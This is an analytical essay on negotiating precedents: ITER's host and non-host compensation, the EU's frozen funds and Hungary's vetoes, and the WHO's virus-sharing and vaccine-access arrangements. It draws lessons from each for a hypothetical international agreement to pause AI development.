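Six parties planned ITER: China, the EU, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. CORDIS's *Commission proposes change to ITER negotiating position* put the cost of building and running the reactor at ten billion euros over 35 years. The EU offered a site at Cadarache in southern France, with Russian and Chinese support. Japan offered Rokkasho, in the north of its main island, with American and South Korean support. Each side wanted to host the reactor and have the other help pay for it, and they argued for 18 months, according to Physics World's *Europe beats Japan to ITER prize* (2005).

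In September 2004 Japan proposed in writing what the host and the loser should each receive, and the EU replied in November. Their *Joint Paper*, dated 5 May 2005, sets out the terms they agreed and refers only to a "Host" and a "non-Host".

| | Host | Non-host |
|---|---|---|
| Share of construction cost | 50%, plus site preparation | 10% |
| Share of components supplied | 40% | 20% |
| Share of staff | 40% | 20% |
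| Director-general | Supports the non-host's candidate | Proposes a candidate |
| Joint research on the non-host's territory | €339 million | €339 million |

The other four parties would also pay 10 per cent each, so the non-host would get twice their share of the contracts and jobs for the same contribution. The extra contracts were worth about 302 million dollars at 1989 prices, which ITER used for its accounts. The host also promised to support the non-host's bid for DEMO, a later demonstration reactor, if countries built it together. The host would hold many of the governing council's meetings on the non-host's territory and accept voting weights that kept the host from dominating the council. The voting weights were power-sharing, while the contracts and research money were benefits.

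Ministers from the six parties met in Moscow on 28 June 2005 and chose Cadarache as the site. Their *Joint Declaration by the Representatives of the Parties to the ITER Negotiations* (2005) attached the paper and named Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community, as host and Japan as non-host.

### Agreeing on compensation before anyone has lost

The two sides had therefore agreed on nearly all the terms 54 days before they officially named the loser. They still had to choose the components, the director-general and the research projects, which the non-host would pick from a list. They would count the research money in the non-host's currency, so they had not yet settled on yen or euros.

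This weakens the incentive to hold out, because a party that asks for more compensation may end up paying it. Suppose a party thinks it has an even chance of losing. If it gets the payment raised by 100 million euros, it is as likely to pay the extra money as to receive it, so on average it gains nothing. If it thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of losing, it gains 80 million on average, so asking for more is worthwhile.

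Compensation also reduces what a side gains by winning. If hosting were worth a billion euros more than not hosting, and the host paid the loser 339 million, the difference would fall to 322 million. With a payment of 500 million, neither side would have a financial reason to keep fighting for the site.

Japan probably expected to lose. After talks in Vienna broke down in November 2004, EU governments authorised the Commission, the EU's executive, to go ahead at Cadarache with "as many partners as possible", and France said it might double its contribution, according to SpaceWar. Tokyo denounced these methods. The Commission was already suggesting that Japan could have a large experimental reactor and a centre for research on fusion materials instead. The published documents don't show whether Japan had privately given up on Rokkasho by May. If it had, it was negotiating its own compensation,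 and the neutral wording mainly spared it from conceding in public.

But Japan made its first proposal eight months earlier, when it was still campaigning to host the reactor, so it may have offered terms it expected to pay. The EU's threat to build without Japan probably also kept the price down, because Japan could no longer be sure that refusing would stop the project.

### What the settlement cost

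Japan accepted the result. That November, the six parties unanimously accepted Japan's nominee, Kaname Ikeda, as director-general, according to the ITER parties' *Fifth Preparatory Meeting* (2005). Japan signed the ITER treaty a year later, and in February 2007 it signed the joint research agreement, as CORDIS's *Japan and Euratom sign up to fusion cooperation* reported. The parties have not had to settle the site again, because a partly built reactor cannot be moved.

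The EU paid fairly little for this. CORDIS's *EU and Japan initial Broader Approach agreement on fusion research* puts the EU's contribution to the research in Japan at 340 million euros over ten years, equal to 3.4 per cent of ITER's expected cost. Japan had to contribute a similar amount. The yen figure is less certain, because the two sides' paper gave 49 billion and the European Commission later gave 46 billion. The EU also gave up a tenth of the contracts and posts, though it still received components for its money. It may never have to keep its promise about DEMO, which applies only if countries build that reactor together.

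A joint AI project could use the same method to decide where to put its main data centre, or which of several similar ones would shut first in a pause. Its members could set the compensation while each candidate still thought it might be the one paying. This would work less well for the pause itself, because the governments with the most to lose already know who they are. The United States, for example, would hardly agree to generous compensation for the leading country's losses in the belief that the leader might be someone else.

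### Ten billion euros before a summit

The EU's 27 governments must all agree on most foreign policy decisions, each step towards admitting a new member, and the EU's long-term budget. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010 to 2026, opposed much of the EU's support for Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion. The EU was also withholding money from Hungary over corruption and the independence of its courts. It froze more than 30 billion euros in December 2022, according to Euronews (2023). To get all of it, Hungary had to meet 27 "super milestones" and four broader conditions, some of which overlapped.

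Hungary told the Commission on 18 July 2023 that it had met the conditions on judicial independence, which started a three-month assessment, according to IEU Monitoring. On 13 December the Commission agreed, and Hungary could begin to claim up to 10.2 billion euros, while about 21 billion remained frozen.

EU leaders met the next day. Orbán left the room while the other 26 agreed to open accession talks with Ukraine, so they did not need his vote. A few hours later he blocked a 50 billion euro aid package for Ukraine. On Hungarian radio that morning, he said that Hungary should get all the money due to it, not just part of it, and that it would have dozens more chances to stop Ukraine's accession.

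Orbán accepted the aid to Ukraine on 1 February 2024. He had wanted the right to veto it every year, but the other leaders offered only a yearly debate and a possible review after two years. The agreement gave Hungary no new money.

The Commission maintains that it released the 10.2 billion because Hungary had reformed its courts. Didier Reynders, then the EU's justice commissioner, said the reforms were in "full compliance" with the agreed requirements, according to DW's *European Commission unfreezes billions in funds for Hungary* (2023). In court in October 2025, the Commission argued that it had been obliged to release the money because Hungary had met technical conditions set in advance, as Adevărul's *Ungaria riscă să returneze 10 miliarde de euro către UE* reported. Hungary had filed its claim five months before the summit, so the Commission did not invent the procedure to win Orbán's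 vote.

Many members of the European Parliament suspected that the Commission had paid Orbán to drop his veto, according to Euronews (2026). In March 2024 the Parliament asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the decision. Tamara Ćapeta, one of the court's legal advisers, recommended annulment in February 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had allowed payment before the required laws were in force or Hungary was applying them, without explaining why. She also thought it had not sufficiently considered later laws that might undo the reforms. But she rejected the Parliament's claim that the Commission had misused its powers, because the Parliament had not substantiated it.

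Her non-binding opinion supports the Parliament on whether Hungary had earned the money, but not on why the Commission released it. Even if the court annuls the decision, Hungary might not have to repay the money, according to Telex's *Commission's 2023 decision to unfreeze billions for Hungary should be 'annulled'* (2026). Adevărul reported that René Repasi, a German member of the Parliament and law professor, told Politico that if Hungary refused to make a required repayment, the Commission could deduct the sum from other payments.

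If the Commission was trying to buy Orbán's cooperation, it made a poor deal. It could not openly pay for a vote, so it could not make the money depend on one. It could still freeze the money again if Hungary stopped meeting the legal conditions, according to a text published by the Council of the EU, but vetoing aid to Ukraine did not breach those conditions. The 21 billion still frozen also gave Orbán a reason to keep asking for money.

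The money was Hungary's normal share of EU funds, which the EU had withheld to get reforms. If the Commission released it early to win a vote, it gave up some of its influence over Hungary's courts. A joint AI project could face a similar temptation if it had suspended a member's dividends for breaking a safety rule and then needed that member's vote to extend a pause.

### Later vetoes and a new government

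Orbán's government continued to block decisions. For two years it held up about 6.6 billion euros in repayments to EU countries that had given Ukraine weapons, according to ITnews' *Венгрия сняла вето на выплаты ЕС за военную помощь Украине*. It also opposed a loan to Ukraine of up to 90 billion euros for months and, with Slovakia, blocked new sanctions on Russia.

Hungary dropped its opposition to both in April 2026, after Russian oil began flowing again through the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine. LiFO's *Βίκτορ Όρμπαν* (2026) reported that Ukraine had allowed the pipeline to restart to end the veto. Orbán had accused Kyiv of stopping the oil for political reasons, while Kyiv blamed damage from Russian attacks. Ukraine, which needed the loan, made the concession, and the EU did not have to pay. But Orbán had just lost an election on 12 April and had less to gain from keeping the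 veto.

Péter Magyar took over as prime minister in May, and the EU soon began to release the frozen money.

| Date in 2026 | EU money for Hungary | Hungary's position on Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | Commission agrees to unlock €10 billion and €4.2 billion | Magyar denies a link with accession talks |
| Late June | No new release | Hungarian resistance makes the EU scale back its accession timetable |
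| 13 October | EU frees the €4.2 billion | Hungary lifts its veto on two of the six groups of negotiating topics |
| 20 November | Commission clears the €10 billion, with one condition outstanding | Hungary lifts its veto on a first step towards opening the last two groups |

The money and the vetoes twice moved on the same day, which looks like an exchange. Pala (2026) reports in *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress* that Magyar denied any such link in May. *Hungary submits revised EU recovery plan as MEPs demand transparency* (Euronews, 2026) reported in June that some members of the European Parliament were already demanding more openness about the frozen funds.

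Both dates have other explanations. One of Hungary's main complaints was about the rights of ethnic Hungarians in Ukraine. Ukraine's parliament passed a law on minority education on 12 October, the day before Hungary lifted the first of these vetoes, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Ultimele două clustere de negocieri pentru aderarea Ucrainei și Republicii Moldova, deschise* (2026).

The November date also fits the EU's calendar, since Hungary requested the 10 billion on 30 September, the last day it could, and the Commission normally has two months to assess such a request. HotNews.ro's *Fondurile PNRR integrale ale Ungariei, de 10.000.000.000 de euro, deblocate* reports that the Commission found Hungary had met 126 of 127 measures and only partly met the last, a report on its budget rules. Diplomats also suggested to The Kyiv Independent, in *Hungary lifts block on further progress for Ukraine,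 Moldova EU membership bids*, that the new government had delayed to avoid looking soft on Ukraine at home.

### Whether payment led to more vetoes

Hungary blocked several large decisions after December 2023, but this does not show that the payment taught it to do so, because Orbán could already have learned a year earlier that a veto can bring concessions. In December 2022, during a dispute over money, Hungary held up an 18 billion euro loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. It gave way on both as part of a deal in which the other governments cut the amount of its funding they were about to freeze from 7.5 billion to 6.3 billion euros.

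The war also gave Hungary more opportunities to use its veto, because the EU had to keep deciding on sanctions, aid and Ukraine's accession. Orbán's hostility to Ukraine was popular with many of his voters, and he faced an election in 2026. He might have vetoed these decisions even if the EU had never frozen or released any money. Counting vetoes before and after the payment would not separate these causes, and the result would also depend on whether a threat or a long delay is treated as a veto.

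The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that paying for one decision did not secure the next. The 10.2 billion may have helped persuade Orbán to leave the room, but he blocked the aid the same night. The accession process gives a government many chances to block. To open one group of topics, the EU's members must approve a review of the candidate's laws and later agree on a common negotiating position. In November they completed only the review for the last two groups. They still had to agree unanimously on the negotiating positions before opening those talks, possibly on 15 December, according to UA.News' *Hungary has lifted its veto on moving forward with negotiations* (2026).

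The change of government seems to have done more than money to reduce the vetoes. Orbán could have had most of the frozen billions at any time by meeting the EU's conditions, as Magyar did within months. Orbán presumably had more to lose by meeting them. One condition was to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates the misuse of EU money. A joint AI project's offer might likewise fail for years and then succeed after an election. The project could also lose a member it had already paid if a new government opposed the pause.

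After Magyar's election, the new government lifted the veto on repayments for weapons, but the money was still stuck in September because EU countries disagreed about how to split it between old donations and new support, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Top EU court throws out Orban-era attempt to block funds for Ukraine* (2026). The other governments had not had to settle this disagreement while Orbán's veto was in place.

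### Acting without the dissenter

The other governments also looked for ways to act without Hungary. After Orbán blocked the aid in December 2023, several leaders said the other 26 members could fund Ukraine themselves. Shortly before the February summit, the press reported details of an EU paper on how a public decision to cut off Hungary's funds might frighten investors and weaken its currency. EU officials said the paper was background material, not a plan.

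Suspending Hungary's vote was a weaker threat. Article 7 of the EU treaty allows suspension for serious and persistent breaches of the EU's values, but all the other members must first agree that such a breach exists, so a single ally could protect Hungary.

In 2024 the other governments found a narrower way around it. That May they decided to spend income from frozen Russian assets on military aid for Ukraine, and Hungary abstained on the rules for distributing the money. In June the committee in charge ruled that this abstention barred Hungary from voting on the first payment, according to Censor.NET's *EU Court has dismissed claim by previous Hungarian government*. Hungary sued, but in September 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed the case because it has no jurisdiction over such foreign policy decisions. It did not rule on whether the committee had acted lawfully.

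Until December 2025, EU members had to renew the freeze on the Russian central bank's assets unanimously every six months, and Hungary could threaten to release the assets each time. That month, the governments used emergency powers under Article 122 of another EU treaty to stop the bank from recovering them, as RMF24's *Na tę decyzję czekała Moskwa. Klęska Węgier* recounted. Decisions under that article need only a qualified majority.

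A member cannot demand as much when the others can carry on without it, as in the earlier five-member example. This may explain why Orbán settled for a yearly debate in February 2024, although the money he had already obtained may also have helped.

This approach would be less useful in an AI pause. Twenty-six governments can lend money without the twenty-seventh, and the EU could probably have built a reactor without Japan, but the supporters of a pause cannot make up for a dissenter by stopping their own training. They could safely outvote a member that had no advanced chips or AI developers of its own. A member that could train a dangerous model alone could still end the pause after losing its vote, and it would have less reason to stay.

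## Influenza viruses for vaccines: promising access to a future product

Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu abroad and demanded better access to vaccines in return for them. It had no veto over other countries' plans for an influenza pandemic, but those countries needed the virus. Governments have been negotiating ever since over medicines that nobody can make until a pandemic begins. These negotiations are probably the closest precedent for guaranteed access to future AI models, because in both cases the supplier promises something that does not exist yet and that it may badly want for itself.

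### Why Indonesia stopped sharing

For about 50 years, countries had sent free influenza samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing, and manufacturers made vaccines against the most threatening strains. In *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, Garrett and Fidler (2007) put the usual output at 250 to 300 million doses a year, most of which went to people in rich countries.

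Indonesia identified its first human cases of H5N1 in July 2005. That year its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, tried to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu. According to her account in Elbe's *Haggling over viruses*, she could not get any because rich countries with no human cases had stockpiled it. Australia and Thailand gave Indonesia some of theirs.

In late 2006 Indonesian officials learned from a journalist that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from one of their samples. WHO had said in its guidance that its laboratories would not pass samples to others without the supplying country's permission, according to CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008). Companies then offered Indonesia the new vaccines at commercial prices, but it could not afford them for its more than 220 million people.

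Indonesia argued that it was supplying the raw material for a product that would protect other countries first. In *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (2007), one official complained to Intellectual Property Watch of an "unfair mechanism". Indonesian officials set out the case more fully in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), which also claimed sovereignty over biological materials found in the country.

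Critics objected that Indonesia was endangering everyone else by withholding samples that scientists needed to see whether the virus was becoming able to spread easily between people. Garrett and Fidler called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous". A late warning would have harmed Indonesians too, perhaps before anyone else. In *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, Fidler (2008) also rejected Indonesia's claim of sovereignty over the virus. Indonesia had based the claim on a treaty that rewards countries for conserving their plants and animals, but it had done nothing to nurture this virus and was trying to eradicate it.

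The American government said withholding samples would break the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on disease outbreaks. That was uncertain, because the regulations require countries to share "public health information" and do not expressly mention samples. Indonesia could have kept sending samples for surveillance and bargained only over their use in vaccines, but it would have lost much of its leverage.

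### Turning down the first offer

According to Elbe, the WHO offered Indonesia a laboratory upgrade and as much vaccine as it needed in February 2007. Supari refused because she wanted vaccines as a right, not charity, and demanded that the WHO change the whole system. The next month, the United States and Japan promised $18 million to help Indonesia and five other countries produce and stockpile vaccines, but this did not end the dispute either.

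Supari held out for terms that would also benefit other developing countries instead of accepting the February offer, so her government presumably wanted more than payment. Her motives may have been mixed, since some Indonesian officials thought she was distracting the public from other failures. She also wrote that she was happy to learn that the Indonesian strain was more virulent than others, because this gave her country "bargaining power".

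Her leverage would have disappeared if foreigners had obtained the virus elsewhere. This may explain why she wanted to evict an American navy laboratory, which she suspected of sending samples abroad. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007. Two years later the new minister was Endang Rahayu Sedyaningsih, who had been lead author on the officials' 2008 paper. She also refused to return to regular sharing before a global system was in place, Taipei Times (2009) reported.

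Other governments did not copy the tactic. Fidler (2010), in *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*, found that even countries that supported Indonesia kept sharing their samples without asking for anything in return. This is mild evidence against the fear that one holdout encourages others, though Indonesia had not yet won the system it wanted by then.

The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic showed that Indonesia had been right about who would get the vaccine. Rich countries ordered nearly all that manufacturers could make. On 17 September the United States promised to donate 10 per cent of its purchases to the WHO. Six weeks later, after production problems, its health secretary said that Americans at risk would have to come first. Australia likewise told its manufacturer, CSL, to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States.

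Fidler notes that rich countries offered donations only after they learned that the virus was mild and that one dose was enough for an adult. Developing countries had little left to bargain with, because once a pandemic has started, many countries have the virus and any of them can supply a sample. A country that shares viruses in return for a pandemic vaccine therefore has the least to withhold when the vaccine is due.

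### The 2011 framework

In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, a country that finds an influenza virus with pandemic potential should quickly send samples to the WHO's network of laboratories. The laboratories study the virus and prepare versions that manufacturers can use to make vaccines. WHO's *Influenza* (2024) explains that the framework is not legally binding, but the supply contracts that companies sign in return for this material are.

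The WHO's standard contract requires makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two commitments from a list of six. A company can donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine output, or reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO to buy at affordable prices. The WHO can negotiate either figure between 5 and 20 per cent. The other four options are to donate antiviral drugs, to reserve them for the WHO on similar terms, and to grant either of two kinds of licence to manufacturers in developing countries. A vaccine maker could therefore choose the two licences and neither donate nor reserve any doses.

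The percentages apply to doses as they are produced. A company that has promised to donate 10 per cent and makes 50 million doses in a month owes the WHO 5 million that month, even if other customers are still waiting. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute, they must go to binding arbitration, although a ruling that arrived after the pandemic would be of little use.

Companies that use the laboratory network also pay the WHO a combined 28 million dollars a year. The WHO spends most of this on strengthening laboratories, disease surveillance and planning in countries where these are weak. It keeps a small part for the next pandemic and spends a smaller part on running the framework.

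The WHO would decide which countries received the doses. The framework gives priority to developing countries, according to their health risks and needs, but it does not fix each country's share in advance. A government therefore knows roughly how much the WHO should receive, but not how much it would get itself. The World Health Assembly oversees the framework, and an advisory group of 18 independent experts, from three countries in each of the WHO's six regions, monitors how the director-general carries it out.

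By December 2025 the WHO had signed more than 100 contracts and collected 350 million dollars, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. Under the contracts, the WHO would receive about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Elbe cites a 2009 estimate that manufacturers could make 2.5 billion doses of vaccine in the first year of an H5N1 pandemic. If that were still the world's capacity, the WHO would receive 275 million doses, enough for one dose each for about one person in 30 worldwide.

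Anne Huvos, who heads the PIP Framework's secretariat, calls the framework the "only functioning global access and benefit sharing system for public health" in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat* (Huvos, 2026). The yearly payments have worked and have helped 86 countries. But the world has not had an influenza pandemic since the framework began, so no company has yet had to hand over vaccine that its own government wanted.

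### COVAX and the export bans

The COVID-19 pandemic tested a similar promise by COVAX, an international vaccine-buying scheme that aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, mostly to poorer countries that would pay little or nothing. COVAX was run mainly by the vaccine alliance Gavi, the WHO and CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccine research. It had signed contracts in advance, and in early 2021 it relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence.

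In March 2021, infections rose steeply in India, and its government held back exports. By then, COVAX had received 28 million doses from the institute and was expecting up to 90 million more in March and April. By the end of June, COVAX was about 190 million doses behind schedule. India did not let the institute resume deliveries to COVAX until late November, eight months after they had stopped.

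Other governments also restricted exports. From January 2021 the European Union required manufacturers to get permission before exporting vaccines, and in March Italy used the rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The EU exempted COVAX's supplies to poorer countries, but COVAX still had to compete with rich governments that had placed large orders early.

COVAX delivered fewer than 1 billion doses by the end of 2021, less than half its target. Rich countries donated many of these doses, often at short notice and close to their expiry dates. That December, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mainly because they would expire too soon to be used.

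COVAX had delivered almost 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, far more than the 78 million that the WHO distributed in the 2009 pandemic. But the doses came two years late, and vaccines were most useful before people had been infected. A government that receives an AI model two years after its rivals might be similarly disappointed, even if the supplier keeps its promise.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

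The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend the exchange of samples for medicines beyond influenza. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests. The manufacturer would have to donate at least 10 per cent of its production and would reserve the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices.

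This is firmer than the draft that Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, analysed in *Article 10 of zero draft Benefit Sharing Opens Source Dividend* (2023). That draft included the 20 per cent as only one of several options. According to CEPI, the final agreement also commits governments to support factories in more parts of the world and to attach access conditions to research they pay for.

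None of these terms is in force. Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and they cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reported. They failed to finish it by May 2026 and extended the talks by up to a year. After another round of talks in November, they said they still intended to have the annex ready for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). As of December 2026, they are still negotiating, five years after COVAX's failures made the promise urgent.

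Developing countries want enforceable contracts for everyone who uses the shared material. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Companies can now design a vaccine from a sequence alone, as the makers of the first COVID-19 vaccines did, so if they can download sequences anonymously, nobody will know whom to ask for doses.

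In 2022 the manufacturers' main international association offered to reserve part of its members' real-time production for priority groups in poorer countries, provided governments kept trade open and helped those countries pay. But the industry has opposed restrictions on access to pathogens, saying they would slow research. That concern is reasonable, though Indonesia's experience suggests that countries may also stop sharing pathogens if they expect nothing in return.

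The negotiators have not settled whether the annex should cover influenza. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group close to developing countries, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Their caution is understandable, but if a pandemic began before they finished, their countries would have only the influenza framework and whatever donations they could get.

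### Supplies that survive a shortage

A contract is better than a pledge if it is signed before a shortage begins, because it fixes an amount in advance. The United States could postpone its 2009 donation with a single announcement, while a manufacturer that broke its contract with the WHO would face arbitration. But COVAX had a contract with the Serum Institute, and India's government stopped the deliveries anyway. Export bans would threaten the new agreement too, because it gives the WHO no authority over national laws. A joint AI project would therefore need both a contract with the company that owns the model and a promise from the supplying country's government not to block access.

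Production in several countries gives a buyer some protection if one government blocks exports. In 2009 Canada bought its vaccine from a Canadian company because it feared that other countries would ban exports. COVAX had no factories of its own. When India held back supplies of AstraZeneca's vaccine, COVAX could still get doses from South Korea and Europe, but not enough to make up for the loss. Spreading production across countries offers less protection in a severe pandemic, when every government that hosts a factory has the same reason to keep the doses.

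A supplier can more easily keep a promise to share a product when it does not need the product first. Rich countries became more generous with vaccines in 2009 after they found that they needed only half as many doses as expected, and India resumed exports once its own epidemic had eased. But the recipient usually wants the product most when the supplier does too. This is less of a problem for AI models, because a government can share a model and keep using it. The chips that run the models are limited, as vaccine doses are, and in a shortage of computing power a supplier would probably serve its own ministries and companies first. It might also refuse to share a model with military uses, even without a shortage.

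The influenza framework also shows the value of providing some benefits early. Countries have already benefited from the companies' yearly contributions, and will keep those benefits even if the vaccines never arrive. A dissenting government could similarly ask for computing time during the pause as well as access to later models. It would then get something in return for giving up its own training, even if the supplier kept those models for itself.
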